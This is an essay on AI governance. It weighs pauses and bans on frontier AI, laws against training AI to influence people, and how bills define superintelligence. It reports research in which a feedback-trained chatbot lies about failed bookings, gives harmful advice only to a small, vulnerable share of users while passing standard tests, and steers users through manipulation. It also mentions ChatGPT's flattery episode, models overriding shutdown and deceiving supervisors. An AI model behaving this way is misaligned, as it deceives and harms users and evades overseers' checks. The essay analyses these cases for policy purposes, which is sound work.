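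Anthropic has already reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. Elon Musk, who endorsed the September plan, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping capabilities from the public would not address the risk of a model escaping during testing.

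### Why supporters of a ban call pacing insufficient

Sanders and Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by promoting their bill. Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing up on the accelerator (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). ControlAI likewise objects that companies that slow down would still be building the thing that might kill everyone.

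*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long pacing would delay AI progress, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A waiting period of 60–90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

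These are median results from a model with very uncertain inputs. The estimate for the 60–90 day wait is also generous, because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even with those assumptions, the wait would gain only a few months of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A regulator could lengthen the wait or block training, which might gain much more time, but only if officials were willing to use those powers against very valuable companies.

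Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, which is longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not slow down alone for long enough to finish the work without losing its lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

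His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that regulators can't safely pace AI development by judging one model at a time, because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a future model will be. In an essay that Common Dreams describes, they warn that companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, and also a problem for the MIRI draft treaty, whose officials would have to judge research ideas.

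Other critics don't trust the company behind the plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its head proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the November essay but doubted that Anthropic would fight for it. According to Bullock, the company had supported only one federal bill, which included none of the essay's sensible proposals. These are good reasons to want a binding law that AI companies didn't write, but such a law could limit the pace of research instead of banning it.

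Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts the last of these without explaining it, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The question is fair because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, and the September plan had a full pause as its final stage.

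### Would a ban concentrate power?

Ball argued in the debate that researchers can't use theory alone to establish whether a superintelligence is safe, and have to build and test at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore leave this work to some officially approved group with a monopoly, perhaps as part of a "global governmental cartel".

People who worry about extinction have raised similar objections. In the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that the measures favoured by the most pessimistic people could cause a catastrophe. A government might use its control of AI to establish a totalitarian state. It might also be worse than a company at aligning AI.

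Maxwell Tabarrok argued that companies often take more account of the future than governments do. A farmer about to retire has a reason to look after the soil, because ruined soil would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell. Tabarrok admitted that companies' incentives are still badly wrong in important ways. His argument is probably weakest for extinction, because a company's owners can lose no more than everything they have, however many other people die.

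Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, answered that regulation often goes wrong but that a world without it would be in even more danger. He didn't support AI regulation in general, and feared that large companies could bend rules to exempt themselves. He thought a plain pause would be harder to corrupt than complicated rules. Another participant, Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, supported a pause partly because he expected advanced AI to make totalitarianism more likely.

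A national ban that exempts the armed forces would create roughly the monopoly that Ball describes. The MIRI draft avoids this by binding governments too.

### Secret work and foreign rivals

A ban might also push research into secret or military laboratories, where outside evaluators could not check its safety and staff could not easily warn the public. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

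Supporters of a ban can reply that a covert project would have fewer people, less compute and no published research to build on. It would probably progress more slowly than the open industry does now. In 2024, Kokotajlo proposed that, at a minimum, companies be required to publish what their internal systems can do, to prevent secret projects. That might work for companies, but a government would be unlikely to report on its own military laboratory. The harm from secrecy therefore has to be weighed against the reduction in the total amount of work, and nobody has good figures for either.

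The same argument applies between countries. If the United States stopped and China did not, China might build superintelligence first, perhaps with less care. A paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models this as a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on how far apart they are, how much winning is worth, how bad losing control would be, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Under some conditions both would rather pause but each fears the other will cheat, while under others the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up.

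The objection fully holds only if the country that is behind sprints to catch up. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe stops that sprint, but losing access to chips does not. Amodei's plan relies heavily on keeping chips from China, so the model gives some reason to doubt his plan as well as a unilateral ban. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make the danger manageable, and Lifland's plan allows the United States to resume research. Neither reply would help much if China could get far ahead without anyone noticing.

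### Unused compute

Another objection, raised in the debate over the 2023 letter, is that a pause in training lets unused compute build up. Suppose that each year the stock of AI chips doubles and better algorithms make each chip three times as useful. Without a pause, the largest possible training run becomes six times as effective each year, and researchers can study the models from each step. After a three-year pause, it would be 216 times as effective as before, and the first company to resume could make the whole jump at once.

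Lifland's low estimate for Anthropic's postponement shows a mild version of this, since research continued while the large training run waited.

The objection is strong against a pause that leaves chip factories and algorithm research alone, but much weaker against the MIRI draft, which would restrict research on both chips and algorithms and put large clusters under inspection. So it gives someone who already wants a long pause a reason to prefer a broader ban. But broad restrictions are harder to agree on and enforce, and any progress made despite them would still accumulate until the ban ended.

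### The cost of waiting

A ban would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Matthew Barnett estimated the harm of a delay in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would let about 56 million people die, so it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today.

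Kokotajlo thought a one-year pause would easily meet this test if it came just as AI reached human level. He guessed that it would improve the chance of a good outcome by at least 10 percentage points. Barnett doubted that any measure could improve it that much, because he put the total risk at not much more than 10%.

A long ban is harder to justify this way. At 0.7 points a year, the loss from a 20-year delay would be 14 points. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% and counted only people alive today should then reject a 20-year halt, even if it removed the risk entirely. This weakens MIRI's argument from a 10% risk, at least for a ban that lasts decades.

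But the calculation assumes that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is very unlikely. It also leaves out future generations and the medical tools that would stay legal under most proposed bans. Changing any of these assumptions makes a long ban look better.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Ball and Tegmark disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. When asked for a probability during the debate, Ball said 0.01%, but later explained that he had made the number up because he doesn't consider the concept serious. He doesn't think anyone has shown in enough detail how extinction would happen. Tegmark thinks disaster is very likely if AI remains unregulated.

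Evidence can persuade people to change their views about at least the smaller risks. In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI models that might help cause disasters such as cyberattacks or biological attacks. He said he would reconsider if he saw a model that could reason deliberately. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time the bill failed, and Ball later supported a narrower California law, SB 53.

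They also disagree about whether society will have time to learn from experience. Ball expects safety standards to develop over the next decade or longer, and accepts that they might arrive after superintelligence. He also expects that by about 2030 a system will outperform everyone at law and programming and will speed up AI research. He can hold both views because he thinks such a system could be safe, but if he is wrong, the standards would come too late.

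Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work might be enough to solve alignment, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of the problem remains, so a government would have to choose the length of a pause without knowing whether it was long enough.

Tegmark believes that companies can deliver most of the benefits of AI with specialised, controllable tools. Ball's example of a beneficial system, however, is a general one that has largely solved mathematics and is transforming several sciences. If the greatest benefits require a system like that, a ban on superintelligence would prevent far more good than Tegmark supposes.

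## Could a law forbid training AI to influence people?

A ban on training AI to influence people would address a more ordinary danger than extinction, and would not restrict chips, compute or most research on algorithms. People who never think about superintelligence could still want such a law, for instance to protect teenagers from a chatbot that has learned to keep them talking. But many harmless products also learn from people's reactions, so the ban would need careful wording.

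### Why changing people can pay

When reinforcement learning runs over a series of steps, engineers usually write the total reward as a discounted sum:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The first reward is r₁, the second is r₂, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Only the next reward matters at γ = 0, and all rewards count equally at γ = 1. Since nobody knows the rewards in advance, the goal of training is to maximize the expected value of their discounted sum.

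If a system's rewards come from a person's behaviour, each reward depends on the person's tastes, mood, beliefs and habits at that moment, which the system's actions can alter. An action that earns little now may change the person in ways that bring more reward later. Training reinforces such actions whenever they raise the total reward, even if no engineer intended the system to change anyone.

For example, suppose a video app shows a user one item in each of ten rounds and scores a point for every click. If it shows varied items, the user clicks 30% of the time, for an expected 3.0 clicks. If it shows extreme items, the user clicks 20% of the time in the first five rounds, then acquires a taste for them and clicks 60% of the time in the last five, for an expected 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0 clicks.

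A system that looks one round ahead shows varied items, because they have a 30% chance of a click and the extreme items have 20%. A system that looks ten rounds ahead, with no discounting, shows the extreme items and changes the user. The extreme items first come out ahead at seven rounds, with 2.2 expected clicks against 2.1. If the system looks ten rounds ahead but discounts later clicks, it chooses the extreme items once the discount factor γ is above about 0.80. So two apps with the same reward, users and videos could differ in whether they change people because of a single number in their code.

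Legislators could therefore limit how far ahead a system may plan, which seems like an easy rule, but it wouldn't stop a system from feeding the extreme taste if the user had already picked it up elsewhere. Even a system that looks only one round ahead would do so, since 60% is higher than 30%. A limit also wouldn't help if one message could change the person immediately.

### Evidence from recommenders and chatbots

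The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that social media had already done something like this. He wrote that an algorithm that maximises clicks can succeed by making users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably.

The main challenge to this claim is that the strategy only works if the system plans ahead. Many recommenders (systems that choose which posts, videos or products to show) only predict the next click, so their training would never reinforce a strategy that loses clicks for five rounds. It is also hard to show that a recommender changed anybody. A user who watches more and more extreme videos may have acquired a taste for them through the app, or may have had it already. Russell's mechanism is mathematically sound, but how much it has changed people's politics is still uncertain.

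The evidence for chatbots is more direct. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users and gave the ratings. The conversations covered therapy, politics, ticket booking and advice on risky decisions.

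The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged drug abuse and violence when users wanted it to. When a booking failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they gave error messages bad ratings and couldn't see what had happened. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.

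The advice conversations are the closest to the video app, because the chatbot gained by changing what the user did. But the researchers designed these simulated users to enjoy the harmful choice and then give better ratings, which they admit was unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot mostly told people what they already wanted to hear. That could do just as much damage, but a ban on changing people might not cover it.

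In a second version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them harmful advice, while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model, so an inspector who relied on such tests would have passed it.

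Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour very little but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A law that allowed this kind of training if companies filtered the data might therefore produce manipulation that is harder to notice.

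Most of these conversations gave the chatbot only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried planning over up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. So a legal limit on planning ahead would not have prevented the harm they found.

The experiments used small models from 2024 and involved no real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others that used human evaluators and found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who rate them. They also cite two studies that found an incentive for recommender systems to shift users' preferences, but these also used simulated users.

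OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its usual pre-release tests had looked good. This is decent evidence that user ratings can make a popular product behave in ways its developer doesn't want, but because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

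### How persuasive AI already is

A company doesn't need to train a model on people's reactions to make it persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, instructed existing models to persuade and compared them with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

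The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

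The AI also influenced how much people gave to charity. Participants talked to either the AI or a professional fundraiser, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which most voters would not do for a campaign's chatbot. One conversation probably doesn't change most people for long, but talking to the same chatbot every day, which the experiments didn't test, might affect someone much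 more.

The results make a law harder to write. If a model persuades people mainly by producing many relevant claims quickly, that ability is very close to what makes an assistant well-informed, and a law couldn't forbid companies to develop persuasive models without affecting well-informed assistants too. A ban on training AI to influence people would instead have to prohibit rewarding models for people's reactions, and would then miss a persuasive system that nobody had trained that way.

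### What existing laws and bills cover

Legislators have tried several ways to restrict manipulative or companion AI. Most of their bills and laws cover products or experiments on users rather than training.

| Law or bill | What it restricts | Stage it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US DETOUR bill | Experiments that manipulate users' emotions; manipulative interfaces | Research on users, and design | Lapsed |
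| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a)–(b) | Manipulation and exploitation that cause significant harm | Sale and use | In force |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Companion-style services | Services and their design | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| China's AI ethics review measures | Some high-risk work that affects behaviour, emotions or health | AI activities, under review | Issued in March 2026 |
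| Tennessee SB 1493, as introduced | Training AI for any of eight purposes | Training | Turned into a study |

**The DETOUR bill.** The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act would have restricted online platforms' experiments on their users. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, first introduced it in April 2019, and it covered platforms with more than 100 million users, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The DETOUR Act* (2019). A later version, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), would have barred a platform from dividing users into groups for an experiment designed to manipulate their emotions unless each user expressly agreed. Accepting the general terms of service would not have counted as agreement, and nobody under 17 could have consented. A review board, appointed by the company and registered with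 the Federal Trade Commission, could have rejected an experiment.

These research rules would leave large gaps. They would not cover an experiment that changed people's votes with facts rather than emotion, or a training run that produced emotional manipulation by accident, because the bill covers only interventions that a researcher *designed* to manipulate emotions. The rules on interfaces had the opposite problem of covering too much. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* argued that the rules in the first version were so vague that, on the broadest reading, they would make nearly all large websites presumptively illegal. The 2023 bill also failed, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* lists it as defunct.

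Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if it meets certain conditions. The technique must substantially distort someone's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social and economic situation, under similar conditions. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges.

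A company can break these rules without intending to manipulate anyone. The European Parliament had the text extended to systems that distort behaviour even if that is not their objective, so the rules could cover a chatbot that learned from its users' ratings to manipulate people. Under the guidelines, a company has a defence if the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

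However, the bans apply only when a company sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before then, and Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The exemption also covers research aimed at a product, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines leave the training stage outside the Act. A European company could therefore train a model to manipulate people into changing their minds, so long as it obeyed other laws, such as those on personal data. The ban would apply only when the company put the model to use.

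The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The training that Williams and colleagues did with simulated users would be exempt, but the same training on a company's live customers probably would not. This distinction is fairly sensible, since simulated users can't be harmed, but it means a company can finish building a manipulative system before any regulator gets involved.

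The law is less clear when a company uses a system only on its own staff. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act exempts in-house development, while the guidelines count it as putting a system into service. The guidelines don't settle the matter because, as the European Commission notes, they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

Five Chinese agencies issued rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, that took effect on 15 July. The rules limit how models may behave and make providers liable for breaches, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. One article sets a design requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, and another requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave. These duties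 apply to companies that offer a service, but they may affect training indirectly, because a company that has to keep a chatbot's behaviour within limits has a reason to choose the chatbot's training rewards carefully.

China has gone further in supervising the work itself. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, rules from March 2026 require organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. The rules also require expert review of some high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health. If "AI activities" includes research, as the phrase suggests, China already restricts some research on influencing people but allows it with approval, much as other countries do with medical trials.

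**Tennessee's felony bill.** Of these texts, only the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026), introduced in December 2025, would have made training a crime. Anyone who knowingly trained AI for any of eight purposes would have committed a Class A felony, one of the state's most serious grades of crime. The purposes included encouraging suicide, encouraging murder, providing emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being. People harmed by such training could also have sued for at least $150,000, and a court could have ordered the company to retrain its model.

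National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill would criminalise core features of nearly every major chatbot. The bill's text supports this. A model that responds kindly to a bereaved user gives emotional support, and one with a realistic voice simulates a human being, both of which the bill covered. The drafters excluded customer-service bots and some voice assistants from their definition of a chatbot, but the offence covered training any "artificial intelligence", which they defined far more broadly, so the exclusions would have protected nobody. The bill also had no research exemption, so a scientist who trained a model to encourage suicide in order to build software that detects such messages would have committed the felony.

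However, the bill could have missed the problem that Williams and colleagues found. A company that rewarded its chatbot for good ratings could argue that it had not *knowingly* trained the model to encourage anyone's drug habit or loneliness, because the model had learned to do so on its own.

Some websites wrongly report that the felony became law. Legislators put off the decision about training by replacing the whole bill with a request for a study, which became law in May, and the report is due by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*. TACIR, the state advisory commission carrying out the study, confirms the change in its *Research Plan* (2026), which also describes Tennessee's other chatbot bills this year. One would have kept chatbots that might encourage self-harm away from minors, and legislators turned that into a study too. Another, which would have required safety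 plans from developers, failed. The only chatbot rule to pass was a narrow one about how companies present their products. It forbids a chatbot to present itself to the public as a qualified mental health professional.

### Testing a one-sentence ban

A simpler law might replace Tennessee's list of purposes with a limit on the reward used in training. It could read: "No one may train an AI system on a reward that depends on what a person does, believes or feels." The table applies this draft to five invented or simplified cases.

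| Case | How the system learns | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Video recommender | Reward for clicks and viewing time | Illegal |
| Companion chatbot | Reward when users come back | Illegal |
| General assistant | Reward for good ratings from paid raters | Illegal |
| Stop-smoking app | Reward for each day without a cigarette | Illegal |
| University persuasion experiment | No training; researchers instruct an existing model | Legal |

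The draft forbids too much. Developers commonly use human ratings to make assistants helpful and to teach them to refuse dangerous requests, so the ban would remove a standard safety method. Training on ratings from paid raters is also less dangerous than training on ratings from users. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about the paid rater, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. Banning the stop-smoking app would be an even worse mistake, because although the app is designed to change people, they installed it because they want to change.

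The draft also forbids too little, because a company could get the same result in ways the draft doesn't cover. Instead of rewarding a recommender for clicks, the company could train one model to predict clicks and have an ordinary program show whichever video scores highest. The training objective would then be accurate prediction, which doesn't depend on changing anyone. The company could also train with simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did. Their training involved no real people, so the draft would permit the experiment that best shows the danger.

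The reward-based draft would not cover a companion chatbot trained to copy thousands of affectionate conversations, because no reward would depend on its users. Lonely people might still become attached to it. Tennessee's bill would have covered this chatbot because the bill named the purpose of the training.

The draft allows the university experiment because the researchers don't train a model. That seems right for the university, but the draft would also allow a political campaign to give the same model the same instructions and use it to talk to millions of voters. If the researchers then trained a model on how much each conversation changed people's opinions, the draft would forbid it, even if they only wanted to learn how to detect or resist such a model.

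Drafters could close some of the loopholes by adding the words "or on a prediction or simulation of it". The ban would then cover simulated users and probably click predictors. But it would also cover much harmless work, such as training a model to predict which patients will miss an appointment. To exclude such work, drafters would need to add a test of intent, harm or consent.

### Could intent, harm or consent tests fix it?

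An intent test would forbid only training that aims to change people. It would protect the patient model and the general assistant, whose developer wants accurate and useful answers. But the worrying cases are mostly unintended. OpenAI didn't want a flattering chatbot, and the people who run a recommender may want only clicks. A strict intent test would also reward companies for not finding out what their systems do. Drafters could reduce this problem by also covering companies that know about the effect and carry on, and by requiring companies to look for such effects.

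A harm test, like the one in the EU's ban, would allow influence that does little damage. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a music service that detects a listener's mood and suggests songs to match, while limiting depressing ones. A harm test would also allow the stop-smoking app without requiring consent. But it is hard to apply to training, because nobody has used the system yet and inspectors would have to predict the harm. The therapy chatbot that manipulated 2% of its users shows how easily ordinary tests could mislead them. Williams and colleagues think only the company that trained such a model could look for the problem properly, because the search requires the kind of conversations used in training.

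Small effects on many people are also hard to regulate. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm in the Act's sense. A chatbot that shifted a million people's views by two points might not harm any of them, but could still affect the result of a close referendum. A law could instead be based on the total effect, but lawmakers would then have to decide how much political persuasion is too much, which would make a free-speech challenge more likely.

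Consent works best for the stop-smoking app and the university, because someone can explain the intended change in a sentence and let people refuse. The DETOUR bill's rule that general terms of service don't count as consent would be essential, since otherwise every company would add a paragraph to its terms. Even with that rule, users might click through a separate request as quickly as they dismiss a cookie notice. The people most at risk may also be the most willing to agree. In the therapy experiment, the 2% of users who were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot would probably have consented to anything it suggested. A user also can't consent on behalf of someone the chatbot encourages them to attack.

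A better draft would combine these tests: "No company may train an AI system on what its users do, believe or feel, or on predictions or simulations of this, in order to change those users or knowing that the training changes them, unless each user has separately agreed to that change."

This version would allow assistants to learn from paid raters, who aren't users. The stop-smoking app would be legal with consent. The university's work would also be legal, since a university isn't usually a company. A recommender would be legal until its owner had evidence that it was changing people's tastes. The owner would then have to ask users for consent or train it differently. For children, legislators could remove the consent option, as the DETOUR bill did. The draft still wouldn't cover the companion that learned by copying or the campaign that only writes instructions. Rules on sale and use,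 like the EU's, suit those cases better.

The companion chatbot that is rewarded in training when users come back would remain the hardest case. Its developer could say that users return because the chatbot is good company, while a critic could say that it has made them dependent. The reward is the same either way, so reading the code would not settle the dispute.

A controlled experiment might show whether training a chatbot on return visits harms its users. The company could randomly give some users the chatbot with that training and others a version without it, then measure months later whether the first group was lonelier, saw fewer friends or more often wanted to quit but couldn't. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows that researchers can measure lasting effects in a similar way. But this would be an experiment on people's feelings, and half of them would be using the system suspected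 of harm. A law against optimising humans would therefore need to permit such experiments, with informed volunteers and independent review, or nobody could find out which companies were breaking it.

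## Could a law define and forbid superintelligence?

Drafters can use existing chatbots and recommenders to test the wording of a ban on optimising humans, but nobody has built a superintelligence that they could use to test a ban on superintelligence. Legislators still attempted a definition in two bills in September 2026. Sanders and Casar brought the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to the US Congress, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the UK Parliament.

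### What the two bills would do

The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on systems above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

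In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare its maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would lose their charters and close for good, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). A 2025 Senate bill on advanced AI, S. 2938, was much milder, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). A year of fines at that rate would total $365 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares.

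Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, and the sponsors released the text on 23 September, saying they were introducing it that day. Roll Call still described the proposal as unnumbered that afternoon, so Congress may have recorded it slightly later. MeriTalk gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but on that day the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text wasn't out yet.

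Sobel's bill, which ControlAI drafted, would create criminal offences to support a ban on developing superintelligence. Penalties could include large fines or imprisonment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would also restrict "precursors" to superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban.

### How the American definition changed

Sanders and Casar described superintelligence more narrowly on 23 September than on 3 September. The later description comes from a press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

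| | Summary from the announcement | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds people | Exceeds people |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Or: threat | Could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

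A court would apply the bill's text rather than a summary. Cappelletti, whose news agency received the bill before its release, also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability, so the narrower version is probably closer to what Congress received.

Neither version specifies which humans the system has to beat, and this matters more than the change in wording. Suppose an examiner divides intellectual work into 100 domains and tests a chatbot in each, with these invented results:

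| Compared with | Matches or exceeds in | Exceeds in |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 80 domains | 70 domains |
| The best specialists | 30 domains | 20 domains |

If the law's standard is an average adult, both wordings cover the chatbot. If the standard is the best specialists, the later wording clearly doesn't cover it, because 20 of 100 domains aren't most. The earlier wording still might, since 30 domains could count as a broad range.

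Today's leading chatbots can write programs, translate, summarise contracts and answer medical questions at least as well as most adults. If the comparison is with ordinary people, they would probably fall under the first wording and arguably under the second. If the comparison is with the best specialists, their makers would have a good defence under the second. The result would also depend on how the examiner divided the domains. If programming counted as ten domains instead of one, a system that was good at little else would score much higher.

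The words "or tasks" in the first version could also make it apply to specialised systems. A coding agent might do hundreds of different tasks, all of them in software. A company could argue that software is one domain, but it would have more trouble denying that the tasks cover a broad range. A chess program would probably fall outside both versions.

Without the rule on easily modified systems, a company could train a very capable model, train it a little more to refuse difficult work, and claim that the finished product falls short of the definition. But drafters would have to decide what "easily" means. A modification that takes an expert an afternoon might be impossible for most users, and someone may discover an easy way to improve a model a year after its release.

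The sponsors were right to drop "undermining". A chatbot that spread convincing lies about an election might undermine a government without being remotely able to disempower humanity. A judge would probably have read the word in light of the rest of the sentence, but a company would not want to risk dissolution by relying on that reading.

President Trump told the UN in September that US government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Federal agencies may therefore use the term for ordinary software while Congress considers whether to ban superintelligence. A statutory definition would settle the term's meaning in court, but the public debate could become harder to follow.

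### Precursors that already exist

Another part of the American bill would affect existing systems much more directly. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that quotes the text, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The ban would cover systems that a company used only internally. The bill defines these characteristics as those that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions.

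Reason argues that this would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing today, and the sponsors' statements support that claim. In their September release, they say models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that only automate it.

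The sponsors presumably meant the bill to cover some existing systems. Casar said that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. But he told reporters that it wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill's list of characteristics makes it hard to guarantee that harmless or useful systems would be spared. A model that can predict which molecules are poisonous helps chemists design safer drugs, but might also help someone design a chemical weapon. A chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives humans. The ban on possession could also reach a hobbyist who downloads a model with one of the listed characteristics.

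Drafters could reduce these problems by specifying how much of each ability is too much. For example, they could cover deception only when a model deceives the people responsible for supervising it.

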